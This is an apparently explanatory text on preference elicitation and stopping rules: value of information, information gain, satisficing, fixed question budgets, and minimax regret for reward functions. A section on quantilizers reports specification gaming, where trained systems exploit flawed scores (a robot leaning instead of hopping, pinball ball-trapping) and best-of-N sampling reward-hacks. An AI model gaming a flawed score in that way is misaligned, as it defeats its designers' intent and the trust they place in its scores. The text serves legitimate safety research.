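The system asks standard gamble questions, which can use any odds, so there are infinitely many possible questions about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove, for independent utilities, that the most valuable cut-off is always a point where two strategies tie, and that the number of strategies worth considering for any one outcome is no larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree. With the four plans, if the assistant can split the range of w at any point s up to 0.75, the question is worth 6s − 8s², which is largest at s = 0.375, where A and B tie.

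The system measured losses in utility, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The mean loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 with the looser threshold and between 0.001 and 0.015 with the tighter one, depending on age. The longest interviews took 16 questions with either threshold. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the system rarely stopped too early. Its cut-offs were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, which should make the questions easier to answer.

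The largest individual losses were 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the tighter one. A loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes, and it occurred even though the stopping rule was met. This can happen because the rule limits only the average loss over the posterior, so a woman with unusual preferences can end up much worse off. The tighter threshold cut the largest loss by more than two thirds and required about four or five extra questions, which seems worthwhile for a decision this serious.

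The results on the number of questions are encouraging, but they come from utility functions that researchers had already recorded, and the women did not take part in these interviews. A prior based on only 51 women could also easily have missed a less common set of preferences.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

Even a myopic calculation can take too long in a large problem, because the system has to work out the best option after every possible answer to every possible question. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives a shortcut for questions in which people pick their favourite from k options.

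Any such set can be used as a shortlist or as a question. As a shortlist, it is worth the average value of the option the person picks from it. As a question, it is worth the average value of the best recommendation the system can make after seeing the pick. The system can recommend the pick itself or any other option, including one outside the set, so the second value is never lower than the first.

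The two plans with the highest mean values, A and C, are worth 5.33 as a shortlist, because a person with a low w has to settle for C. They are worth 6.11 as a question, because the assistant can offer B if the person picks C. The shortlist of A and B is worth more than either, at 6.125.

The proof generalises this step to any question by replacing each option with the one the system would recommend if the person picked it. Replacing C with B turns "A or C?" into "A or B?". The new set's value as a shortlist is at least as high as the old set's value as a question. So the best shortlist is worth at least as much as any question. Its value as a question is no lower than its value as a shortlist, so it is also the best question. A recommender can therefore show people the options they are most likely to want and still learn as much as it could from any set of that size.

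A greedy method also gives a good approximate solution to the simpler problem of finding the best shortlist. It starts with the best single option and keeps adding the one that raises the shortlist's value most. In the example it adds A, then B, which raises the value from 5 to 6.125, while C would raise it only to 5.33. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this method to choose which courses of action to show people, and cites a guarantee that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee assumes that people always pick the option they like best.

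Viappiani and Boutilier's exact result also assumes error-free answers. It still holds if people make mistakes at a constant rate, provided the set can have fewer than k options. If mistakes become more common as options get closer in value, the best shortlist is only nearly as good a question as the best one, and Viappiani and Boutilier derive a bound on the difference.

### Questions that are worth something only together

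The shortcut finds the best single question, but a myopic system can miss the value of asking several, as Wang and Boutilier's worst-case rule did. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a camping trip with long hikes for someone. The trip is worth 4 if the person likes both camping and hiking and −4 otherwise, while staying at home is worth 0. The person likes each activity with probability 0.5, independently of the other.

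The trip has a mean value of −2, so the assistant would keep the person at home. Suppose it asks about camping. After a no, the trip is worth −4. After a yes, it is worth 4 or −4 with equal probability, which averages 0 and is no better than staying at home. Neither answer gives the assistant a reason to change its decision, so the question is worth 0, and so is the question about hiking. But with both answers, the assistant could book the trip in the one case out of four where it is worth 4, so the two questions together are worth 1.

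An assistant that asks only when a single question is worth its cost would ask nothing, however low that cost. If each question costs 0.1, the assistant would do better to ask about camping first, and about hiking only after a yes. This plan costs 0.15 on average and gains 1, for a net gain of 0.85. It is worthwhile whenever each question costs less than 2/3.

A threshold on expected loss avoids part of this failure. The expected loss of staying at home starts at 1, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would not stop. It would still have trouble choosing a question, since both useful questions score 0, the same as a question about the person's favourite colour. Expected loss can also rise after an answer, whereas minimax regret cannot. If the person says they like camping, the expected loss of staying at home rises from 1 to 2, because the trip is now more likely to be the better choice.

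Boutilier gives a larger example with seven decisions and six outcomes arranged in a circle. The person strongly likes two neighbouring outcomes and places little value on the other four. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. For each pair, one decision gives either of its outcomes with equal probability. The seventh decision is a safe alternative worth about 0.75.

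Choosing a pair blindly is worth 0.35 on average. If the system learns that the person likes one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the better choice between them is worth about 0.725. This is slightly less than the value of the safe alternative, so a myopic system asks nothing. One more answer can identify the right pair, which is worth about 0.95. Boutilier set the cost of a question at 0.02, so the gain would easily exceed the cost of two or three questions.

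His solution is to treat the whole interview as one problem. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model for making a series of decisions when the system cannot observe the true state. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which costs something and updates the posterior, or make a decision, which ends the process. The value V of having posterior p is

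V(p) = the larger of

- max over x of E[u(x)]
- max over q of (−c(q) + γ × Σ P(r) × V(p after r))

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The first line is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of asking the best question and then continuing in the best way. The system stops when the first is at least as large as the second, so there is no need for a separate stopping rule. In the camping example, with γ = 1 and a cost of 0.1, acting now is worth 0 and asking is worth 0.85.

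V is hard to compute because it depends on a whole probability distribution. Boutilier approximated it in advance so the system could respond quickly during the interview. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this calculation took about 3.3 hours, and each choice then took a few hundredths of a second. He called the results preliminary. The system generally asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too loose. In some runs of the seven-decision problem, it kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to make the best choice.

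Eighteen years later, Viappiani and Boutilier still described this formulation as impractical for nontrivial problems, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* used the myopic version because it was simpler and more common. Looking two or three questions ahead is a compromise that would solve the camping problem, but a system that looks k questions ahead will still miss a group of k + 1 questions that are useful only together.

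### Paying for information that changes nothing

Many systems that learn reward functions avoid this failure by measuring something else. They score a question by its information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the objective. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use it to teach robots which movements a person prefers. The robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. For an unknown weight w,

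information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is sure to happen has 0. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is small when the person would find the answer obvious, whatever their weights are.

Choosing questions by information gain produces sensible ones. Bıyık and colleagues compare it with volume removal, a popular method that tries to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible. They prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Volume removal can also lead a robot to ask whether someone prefers a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer. In their user studies, with 15 participants in simulations and 12 on a real robot, people found the information-gain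 questions significantly easier.

They stop when information gain minus cost is negative for every question. They also prove that looking further ahead would not help. On average, a question adds no more information after other questions than it would add now, because the answers partly overlap. If the best question's cost exceeds its information gain now, a longer list of questions cannot make up the difference. Value of information lacks this property. In the camping example, the question about hiking is worth 0 at first and 2 after a yes to camping.

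The proof compares stopping with asking every question on a fixed list. It does not cover plans that continue only after certain answers, and such a plan can be worthwhile even when the robot would stop under the rule. Suppose 99% of people have standard preferences and the rest are spread evenly over 1,024 unusual types. Asking whether someone is standard gains only 0.08 bits, so if each question costs 0.1 bits, the robot would stop. But for the 1% who are unusual, ten more questions would gain 1 bit each. A plan that asks the first question and continues only if the person is unusual gains, on average, about 0.07 bits more than it costs.

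A more basic problem is that information about the objective may not affect the decision. Once the person has picked A over B, expected loss is 0 and no further question has any value. But if the person answers questions about gambles without error, the assistant can still halve the remaining range of w with each question, gaining 1 bit each time. If it keeps asking whenever the gain exceeds half a bit, it will never stop. With noisy answers, the gain would shrink as the posterior narrows, so the assistant would eventually stop, but only after asking many questions that were very unlikely to change the plan.

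The rule can also stop too early, because it ignores the size of the possible loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a plan would be terrible for someone, and one question would settle it. The answer would provide 0.29 bits of information on average. If the system asks only when it expects to gain more than half a bit, it would not ask this question, whether the possible loss was 1 or 1,000.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule only in simulation, where it stopped close to the point that gave the largest total of information gain minus cost. The rule is designed to maximise that total, so the result is little evidence of whether the user got a better robot for their time. The cost was lower for questions in which the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, and it included a constant tuned on 100 simulated users, so it did not represent the user's time. For each simulated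 user, the researchers found when the learned weights had stopped getting much closer to the true ones, and which constant would make the rule stop there. They then used the average constant for 100 new simulated users. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) sets the constant in the same way. This is a reasonable way to detect that learning has levelled off, but it requires knowing the users' true weights, and the robot may have been able to choose the right movement long before that point.

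Information gain still has advantages. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) prefers it partly because measuring improvement in the final decision takes much more computation. It also shows that the lower bound on classification error rises with the remaining entropy, so a system that needs to predict a person's choices in general has to reduce that entropy. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) calls this goal "pure preference elicitation", as opposed to improving a particular recommendation.

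Information gain is most attractive when the system will use the learned objective for many later tasks. A household robot may not need to know exactly how much someone cares about speed to carry today's plates, but it may need to know for next week's tasks. If the designer can list the later tasks, the system can include them when it calculates the value of information. Otherwise, information gain is a reasonable substitute for choosing questions. It is a poor basis for deciding when to stop unless each bit of information can be converted into an amount the user would gain.

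### What a loss of 1 means

Expected loss depends on how the designer scales each objective, because it is a posterior average that adds up values under different objectives. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) shows that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how each utility function is represented.

Suppose w is 0 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45. On the original scale, A is worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 on average and B is worth 0.55 × 6 = 3.3, so the assistant takes A. If we instead divide the values under each objective by the value of its best plan, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0 at w = 0, and the reverse is true at w = 1. B now has a mean value of 0.55 and A has 0.45, so the assistant takes B.

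The person's preferences have not changed, because multiplying an objective by a positive number leaves every choice they would make under it the same, including choices between gambles. Their choices therefore cannot show which scale is right, and both scales seem reasonable. The first gives a point of speed under one objective the same importance as a point of care under the other. The second gives the gap between the best and worst plans the same importance under both objectives.

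Boutilier looks to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which these averages make sense. He had raised the problem in a footnote to his earlier POMDP paper, suggesting that a "disquieted reader" could think of the utilities as expected amounts of money. This works well in procurement, where losses are already measured in money, but is harder to apply to prenatal testing.

Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities, but it still needs a common unit because it compares the size of a loss under one objective with the size of a loss under another. On the original scale, C has a max regret of 4 and D has 7. If each objective is rescaled so that its best plan is worth 1, C has a max regret of 0.67 and D has 0.70. The assistant still takes C, but a slightly larger change of scale would make it take D. Rescaling also changes the effect of a stopping threshold of 1. On the original scale,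 the assistant would have to ask more questions, while on the new one no plan could have a regret above 1, so the assistant could stop immediately.

Error-free comparisons cannot determine the unit, because doubling every value doubles every regret without changing which option a person prefers. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* uses this freedom to restrict each of the objective's coefficients to between −1 and 1 when there is no other information. The designer also chooses the unit in the four-plan example, by assuming that the weights on speed and care add up to 1.

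Standard gambles measure every outcome against the same two anchors, such as the best and worst possible outcomes, which have the same values under every objective. A loss of 0.1 then always means a tenth of the gap between the anchors, so the designer can clearly state a threshold or the cost of a question. This still assumes that the gap is equally important under every objective, and a different pair of anchors could lead to a different choice. The two scales in the example above differ in their anchors. The original scale uses an imaginary outcome that scores 10 on both speed and care and another that scores 0 on both, while the other scale uses the best and worst of the four plans.

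A model of how people make mistakes provides another kind of unit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the system can infer the difference in value between two options from how often the person picks the worse one. Viappiani and Boutilier write γ for the number that multiplies this difference in the model (unrelated to the discount factor above). The person picks the worse option about 27% of the time when the two differ by 1/γ, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5/γ. The system can therefore measure values in units of 1/γ using only comparisons.

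That unit measures how consistently someone answers, which may have little to do with how much they would mind a bad result. Someone can be certain which of two colours they prefer but hesitate for days between two medical treatments. A system that relies on the noise model would rate the colour choice as more important, and it would treat a bad result as less serious for someone who answers carelessly.

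## Stopping when an option is good enough: satisficing and fixed budgets

Minimax regret and expected loss both measure a plan against the best one, so the assistant has to work out which plan would be best under many different weights. A satisficing assistant instead sets a threshold for what counts as good enough, called an aspiration level, and takes the first plan that reaches it.

### The house seller and the first acceptable offer

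The economist Herbert Simon proposed this kind of rule in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic theory assumed that people can assign a value and a probability to every outcome and calculate the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. He wanted a model of rational choice that people could follow with the information and computing capacity they have.

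One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house, who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Any sensible seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon replies that the seller may never have both offers at once. If offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before the next arrives, taking the first offer above $15,000 is a complete rule.

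As people search, their aspiration level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find, so the search usually ends with an acceptable option. People can also look for new options instead of lowering their level. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring a very large profit or ruin, and they could not calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the listed choices and tried to invent safer ones.

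Satisficing can greatly reduce calculation. Simon estimated that a sequence of 16 chess moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

An aspiration level can even be the optimal rule, if the seller knows enough. Simon shows that the right level on any day is the price the seller can expect from refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the seller must sell by the third day. On day three the seller takes any offer, which is worth 5 on average, so the level for day two is 5. The offer on day two has a 50% chance of exceeding 5, and offers above 5 average 7.5, so reaching day two is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.25, which is the level for day one.

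To calculate these levels, the seller needs almost complete information about future offers. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts the price. Simon argues that people also generally don't know the cost of searching, and that they have no fixed weights for combining different kinds of payoff. If they could measure the search cost in the same unit as the payoff, they could calculate how long to keep searching, much as a value-of-information rule does.

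An assistant has far more computing power than a house seller, so limited computation is a weaker reason for it to satisfice. Computation can still be a constraint, since Boutilier's POMDP method needed hours for a problem with four outcomes. Limited knowledge is a stronger reason, because more computing power does not help the designer find out how much a question annoys the user.

In 1956 Simon followed up with a paper about an organism that has to meet several needs in an uncertain environment. In a later account of the paper, quoted in *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012), he compares satisficing to natural selection, in which survivors need only be fitter than the competitors that lose.

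*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research on when such rules work. Satisficing is typically inferior when people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can outperform complex strategies when nobody can list the possible outcomes, or when the problem is too large to solve. The four-plan problem has neither difficulty, so it shows clearly what a satisficer gives up.

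### Four ways to be good enough when the objective is unknown

Unlike the house seller, who can see how much an offer is worth, the assistant cannot see how much a plan is worth, because that depends on w. It can still apply an aspiration level, but the designer has to decide what reaching the level means. We write k for the level, and U and MR(x) are again the feasible set and the max regret of x.

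- Guaranteed level: accept x if u(x) ≥ k for every u in U.
- Percentile level: accept x if u(x) ≥ k with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Robust satisficing: choose the x that keeps u(x) ≥ k for the largest range of errors around an estimate of u.
- Regret tolerance: accept x if MR(x) ≤ t, where t is the largest loss the designer will allow.

#### A guaranteed level

Simon handles the guaranteed level by giving each option several payoffs and requiring all of them to be satisfactory. The payoffs can be for different members of a group, for values with no common unit (such as a job's salary and its climate) or for different possible consequences. In the assistant's case, each option has one payoff for each feasible objective.

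If w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, a plan's lowest possible value is the lower of its two scores, which is 0 for A and B, 2 for C and 3 for D. Requiring a value of at least 2 for every w is therefore the same as requiring at least 2 on both speed and care. A person can set this requirement without deciding how to trade speed against care, which is an advantage over rules that require the person to compare whole plans.

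A level of 2 admits C and D. If the assistant checks D first, it stops there, and a person whose w is 1 gets a plan worth 3 when A would have given them 10. The assistant knows that D is worth at least 2, but it doesn't know that the person might be losing 7, because it never looked at A. To find out, it would have to calculate D's max regret, which is the kind of work satisficing is meant to avoid.

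Raising the level to 3 does not help this person, because only D qualifies. An assistant that keeps raising a guaranteed level until no plan can meet a higher one ends up making the maximin choice.

At a level of 4, no plan qualifies, so the assistant must ask a question or lower its level. Suppose it asks "A or C?". If the person picks C, w is below 1/3 and B is worth more than 4, so the assistant can stop. If the person picks A, A might be worth as little as 3.33, so the assistant asks "B or C?". If the person now picks C, w is above 0.4 and A is worth more than 4. If the person picks B, w is between 1/3 and 0.4. In that range no plan is worth more than 4, and at most weights every plan is worth less. More questions cannot produce a better plan, so the assistant must lower its level. It can then take B, which is worth at least 3.6.

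#### A level reached with a set probability

A percentile criterion lets the plan miss the level some of the time. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study such criteria for sequential decisions where the rewards, the effects of actions or both may be uncertain. The usual form of the criterion fixes the probability and seeks the highest level the plan can reach with at least that probability. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the result as a (1 − ε)-guarantee.

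If every w is equally likely, the highest levels for the four plans are:

| Required probability | A | B | C | D | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3 | A |
| 70% | 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3 | C |
| 90% | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 | D |

The designer can thus move from a bold choice to a very cautious one by changing a single number. But the criterion ignores how far the plan falls short in the remaining cases. At 60%, the assistant takes A because A is worth at least 4 whenever w is 0.4 or more. It would make the same choice even if A were disastrous at every lower weight. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out more generally, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, that the percentile approach can be less pessimistic than maximin but offers no bound on performance.

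It can also be hard to compute. Delage and Mannor find that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

#### The largest error a target can survive

Robust satisficing starts from a best guess and a target. In Yakov Ben-Haim's version, known as info-gap decision theory, the system picks the option that still meets the target under the largest error in the guess. Suppose the assistant's guess is w = 0.6 and the target is 4. Plan A meets the target until w falls to 0.4, an error of 0.2, while Plan C meets it only until w falls to 0.5, an error of 0.1. Plans B and D miss the target even if the guess is right, so the assistant picks A.

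Lowering the target changes which option the assistant chooses. With a target of 3.2, A still meets it if the weight is off by up to 0.28, and C if the weight is off by up to 0.3, so the assistant chooses C. With a target of 3, it chooses D, which meets the target at every weight.

Long, Sim and Zhou later proposed a version that also accounts for how far an option falls short of the target. It chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall per unit of error in the guess. With a guess of 0.6 and a target of 4, the worst case for both A and C is w = 0, an error of 0.6. Plan A then misses by 4, or 6.67 per unit of error, while C misses by 2, or 3.33 per unit, so the assistant takes C. Ben-Haim's version makes no distinction between a plan just below the target and a plan worth nothing, so it favours A.

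Both versions work without a prior, but they need the initial guess of w. If the assistant had started from w = 0.3, only B would have reached the target of 4, and an error of just over 0.03 would have brought B below it. Robust satisficing is most useful when the designer has a reasonable estimate and doubts only its accuracy.

#### A tolerance on regret

A regret tolerance is an aspiration level set on an option's loss instead of its value. The elicitation loop for minimax regret is therefore a form of Simon's satisficing search. It stops once some option's maximum regret is below the tolerance, even if more questions would lead to a better choice. A threshold on expected loss is also a satisficing rule, applied to the average loss.

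A limit on regret and a minimum guaranteed value can favour different plans. Only C keeps maximum regret to 4 or less, while only D guarantees a value of at least 3, and its maximum regret is 7. Someone who needs a minimum amount of care and speed to get through the day may reasonably choose D, but someone who would be upset to find they had missed a much better plan should choose C.

A regret tolerance also has the practical advantage that enough accurate answers will always satisfy it, because the best plan has a regret of 0 once the assistant knows w. A level on value may be out of reach however much the assistant learns. At w = 0.375, for example, the best plans are worth 3.75 and the level is 4. However, a regret tolerance requires the assistant to compare each plan with the others, so it saves questions but not that calculation.

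### Quantilizers: sampling from the better actions

All four versions assume that the system can describe what the person might want. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, presented in 2016, are a satisficing rule for acting when the objective may leave something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If its objective covers only money, the best-scoring strategy might cause a crash.

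A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution over actions, for example one that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. The system then takes three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the top fraction q, measured by probability under the base distribution.
3. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10% of actions, which is close to Simon's search. A system that draws actions from the base distribution one at a time and takes the first in the top 10% chooses each action with exactly the same probability, after ten draws on average. Just as the market determines the order of offers in a house sale, the base distribution determines the order of this search, so strange actions rarely come up.

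#### Why the cost stays limited

Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer and c(a) for a cost that the objective leaves out. Removing the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of the others by 1/q at most, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If the cost is never negative, it follows that

E[c under Q] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × E[c under D]

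Suppose one in 1,000 actions drawn from the base distribution does 1,000 units of hidden damage, so the expected damage is 1 unit per action. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 units of expected damage. It reaches that limit if all the damaging actions are in the top 10%, where they make up one action in 100. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 units. A system that maximises might take a damaging action every time, doing 1,000 units of damage each time.

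The designer also wants a good score. Say the scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an action's true value is its score minus its hidden cost:

| Rule | Mean score | Highest expected cost | Guaranteed mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the score by 4.5 points and the possible cost by 90. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding poor actions, and very little from finding the best one.

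Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains why some obvious alternatives fail. For example, a system that maximises a weighted sum of the score and its similarity to human behaviour can still settle on one action that people almost never take. If the hidden cost falls on that action, the loss is unbounded.

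#### What the bound assumes

The base distribution must have low expected harm, because the bound is a multiple of that harm. If people already do considerable hidden harm, a 0.1-quantilizer may do ten times as much.

The bound also requires that the hidden part be only harmful, never beneficial. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The base distribution's expected hidden harm is 0, so the designer might think it safe. But if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.1-quantilizer draws only from that half and does harm of 1,000 every time. Carey shows that the bound can be extended to hidden benefits of limited size. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats the unlimited case as the better model for a fully general, autonomous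 task, since ordinary actions can have large effects in either direction.

Finally, the bound applies to only one decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose something goes badly wrong only if the system takes a top-10% action three times in a row. This would happen one time in 1,000 with independent draws from the base distribution, but every time if the system applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each step. Using one quantilizer to choose a whole three-step plan would again limit the probability of failure to ten times its base probability, but this would require a trustworthy distribution over whole plans.

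MIRI also objects to satisficing in general because an easy way to reach any level might be to build a powerful maximiser to do it. A quantilizer has some protection against this. If the base probability of building a maximiser is one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

#### Experiments with flawed scores

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In the first, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. In the second, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but scored by being as far to the right as possible. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

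Systems trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat simple imitation of the human demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and with the car. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Carey points out that the trained quantilizers only approximate the ideal one, which may explain part of the gap. The experiments are stronger evidence for avoiding full maximisation of a flawed score than for choosing quantilizing over imitation.

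#### Choosing the best of N

Developers of language models often use a related method called best-of-N sampling. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. This needs no extra training. The system can return a response only if at least one of the N draws produces it, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on expected cost as a 0.1-quantilizer. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward can rise at first and then fall as N increases, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows.

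### Stopping when the questions run out

In best-of-N sampling, the developer chooses how many samples to draw before seeing any results. Designers commonly fix the number of questions in advance too, in reward learning and elsewhere. A fixed budget is probably the most common stopping rule in practice, because people's time is the resource designers most often have to plan for.

#### Clinicians comparing treatments for Parkinson's disease

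*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard first treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. Each affects tremor, sleep, mood, hallucinations and other symptoms differently, and no standard scale combines these effects into one number. The system therefore shows a clinician two profiles of 13 outcomes each, and the clinician chooses the better one for a patient of a given age, sex and disease duration. The system stops after a fixed number of comparisons, which represents the time the clinician has available.

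The system uses the answers to estimate how often one treatment's outcome would be preferable to the other's for similar patients. It recommends the treatment that wins more than half the time. If a treatment wins 80% of the time, recommending the other has a regret of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it wins 52% of the time, the regret is only 0.04.

Giordani and colleagues tested budgets of 20 to 150 comparisons and four ways of choosing the questions. They varied the size of the difference between the treatments. After 80 comparisons, the typical error in the estimated percentage (the square root of the mean squared error) was as follows, in percentage points:

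| How the system chose questions | Tiny difference | Mild difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| To learn the clinician's whole preference rule | 3.6 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| To predict individual comparisons between the treatments' outcomes | 3.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| To estimate how often each treatment wins | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

All of these systems asked the same number of questions, yet with a strong difference, the error ranged from less than 4 points to almost 16. With a mild difference, aiming at the treatment comparison gave an average regret of 0.012, about a quarter of the regret from trying to learn the whole preference rule. Readers therefore learn little about the quality of a system's recommendations from a report that it "used 80 comparisons".

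The best number of questions also varies from case to case. When the treatments lead to nearly identical outcomes, recommending the wrong one hardly matters, and the clinician could stop early. When the outcomes differ strongly, even the best method had a typical error of almost 12 points after 40 comparisons. A fixed budget takes the same time from the clinician in both situations.

These experiments used a simulated clinician with a known objective, and the patients' outcomes were partly artificial. Giordani and colleagues warn that the results have no clinical meaning. They also modelled a single average clinician, so they have not tested how many comparisons clinicians who disagree would need. The gap between methods at the same budget is large enough to take seriously, but the exact numbers may not hold for real clinicians.

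#### What a budget can guarantee

A fixed budget guarantees that the questions will end and limits how much of the person's time they take. A hospital can schedule 80 comparisons more easily than however many it takes to bring max regret below 1. A fixed budget also makes it easier for researchers to compare methods, as in the Parkinson's experiments.

A budget alone doesn't guarantee anything about the choice that follows. With a budget of one question, the assistant could ask "A or B?" and always find the best plan. If it asks "C or D?" instead and the person picks C, the smallest max regret it can achieve is 2, by choosing plan A.

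The designer can connect a budget to quality if a theorem gives a sufficient number of questions, as one does for the strategy of halving the largest gap. Budgets set by available time or money usually aren't based on such a calculation.

Even so, a system with a budget can calculate max regret or expected loss after the last question, show the person how much they might still be losing, and let them decide whether to answer a few more. It can also do this calculation after every answer and stop early if the loss is already small, so that the budget is only an upper limit.

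## Minimax regret for reward functions and policies

The four-plan problem involves a single choice. Many systems act repeatedly, and each action affects which choices come next, as when a robot turns into one corridor rather than another. The objective is then a reward function, and each option is a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The definition of minimax regret stays the same, but there are usually far too many policies to list, so it is much harder to compute.

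### A policy's value as rewards times visits

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a task. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state. Its value is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

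Suppose the system knows how its actions move it between states but not what the rewards are. It can still calculate a policy's visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted like later rewards. Summing over all pairs of states and actions, the policy's value is

V = Σ r(s, a) × f(s, a), or r · f for short

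This separates f, which the system can work out alone, from r, which it has to learn from the person.

The four plans fit this form if a fast step earns w, a careful step earns 1 − w and an idle step earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Plan A has 10 fast steps, and B has 6 careful and 4 idle ones. C has 6 fast, 2 careful and 2 idle steps, and D has 3 fast, 3 careful and 4 idle ones. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards gives the same values as before, such as 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w for C.

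Write R for the feasible set of reward functions and F for all the visitation frequencies that some policy can produce. Minimax regret is then

MMR = min over f in F of (max over r in R and g in F of (r · g − r · f))

The system picks f. The adversary picks a reward function r and the rival policy g that is best under it.

F includes policies that randomise, so the assistant can mix plans. A blend of 5/8 A and 3/8 B averages 6.25 fast steps and 2.25 careful ones, and its maximum regret is 3.75, compared with 4 for C. The earlier worry about coin tosses is weaker here because a policy can randomise at every step instead of once at the start, so the person may get a mixture of fast and careful steps rather than all of one plan.

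### The master problem and the subproblem

Regan and Boutilier set out a way to compute this in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2009. It extends the constraint generation that Boutilier and colleagues used for single choices:

1. Start with a short list of adversaries, each a reward function paired with the best policy for it.
2. Solve the master problem: find the policy whose largest regret against the list is smallest.
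3. Solve the subproblem: search the whole feasible set for the reward function and rival that give this policy its largest regret.
4. If that regret is no larger than the master problem's figure, stop. Otherwise add the new adversary to the list and go back to step 2.

For the four plans, the search begins much as it did for single choices. If the list starts with w = 1 and its best plan, A, the subproblem adds w = 0 and B. Solving the master problem then gives the blend of A and B, with a regret of 3.75, instead of C. The subproblem yields no higher regret, so the search ends.

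The master problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. A set of frequencies belongs to F if it satisfies one linear equation per state, which sets the visits to that state equal to the probability of starting there plus the discounted visits that lead into it.

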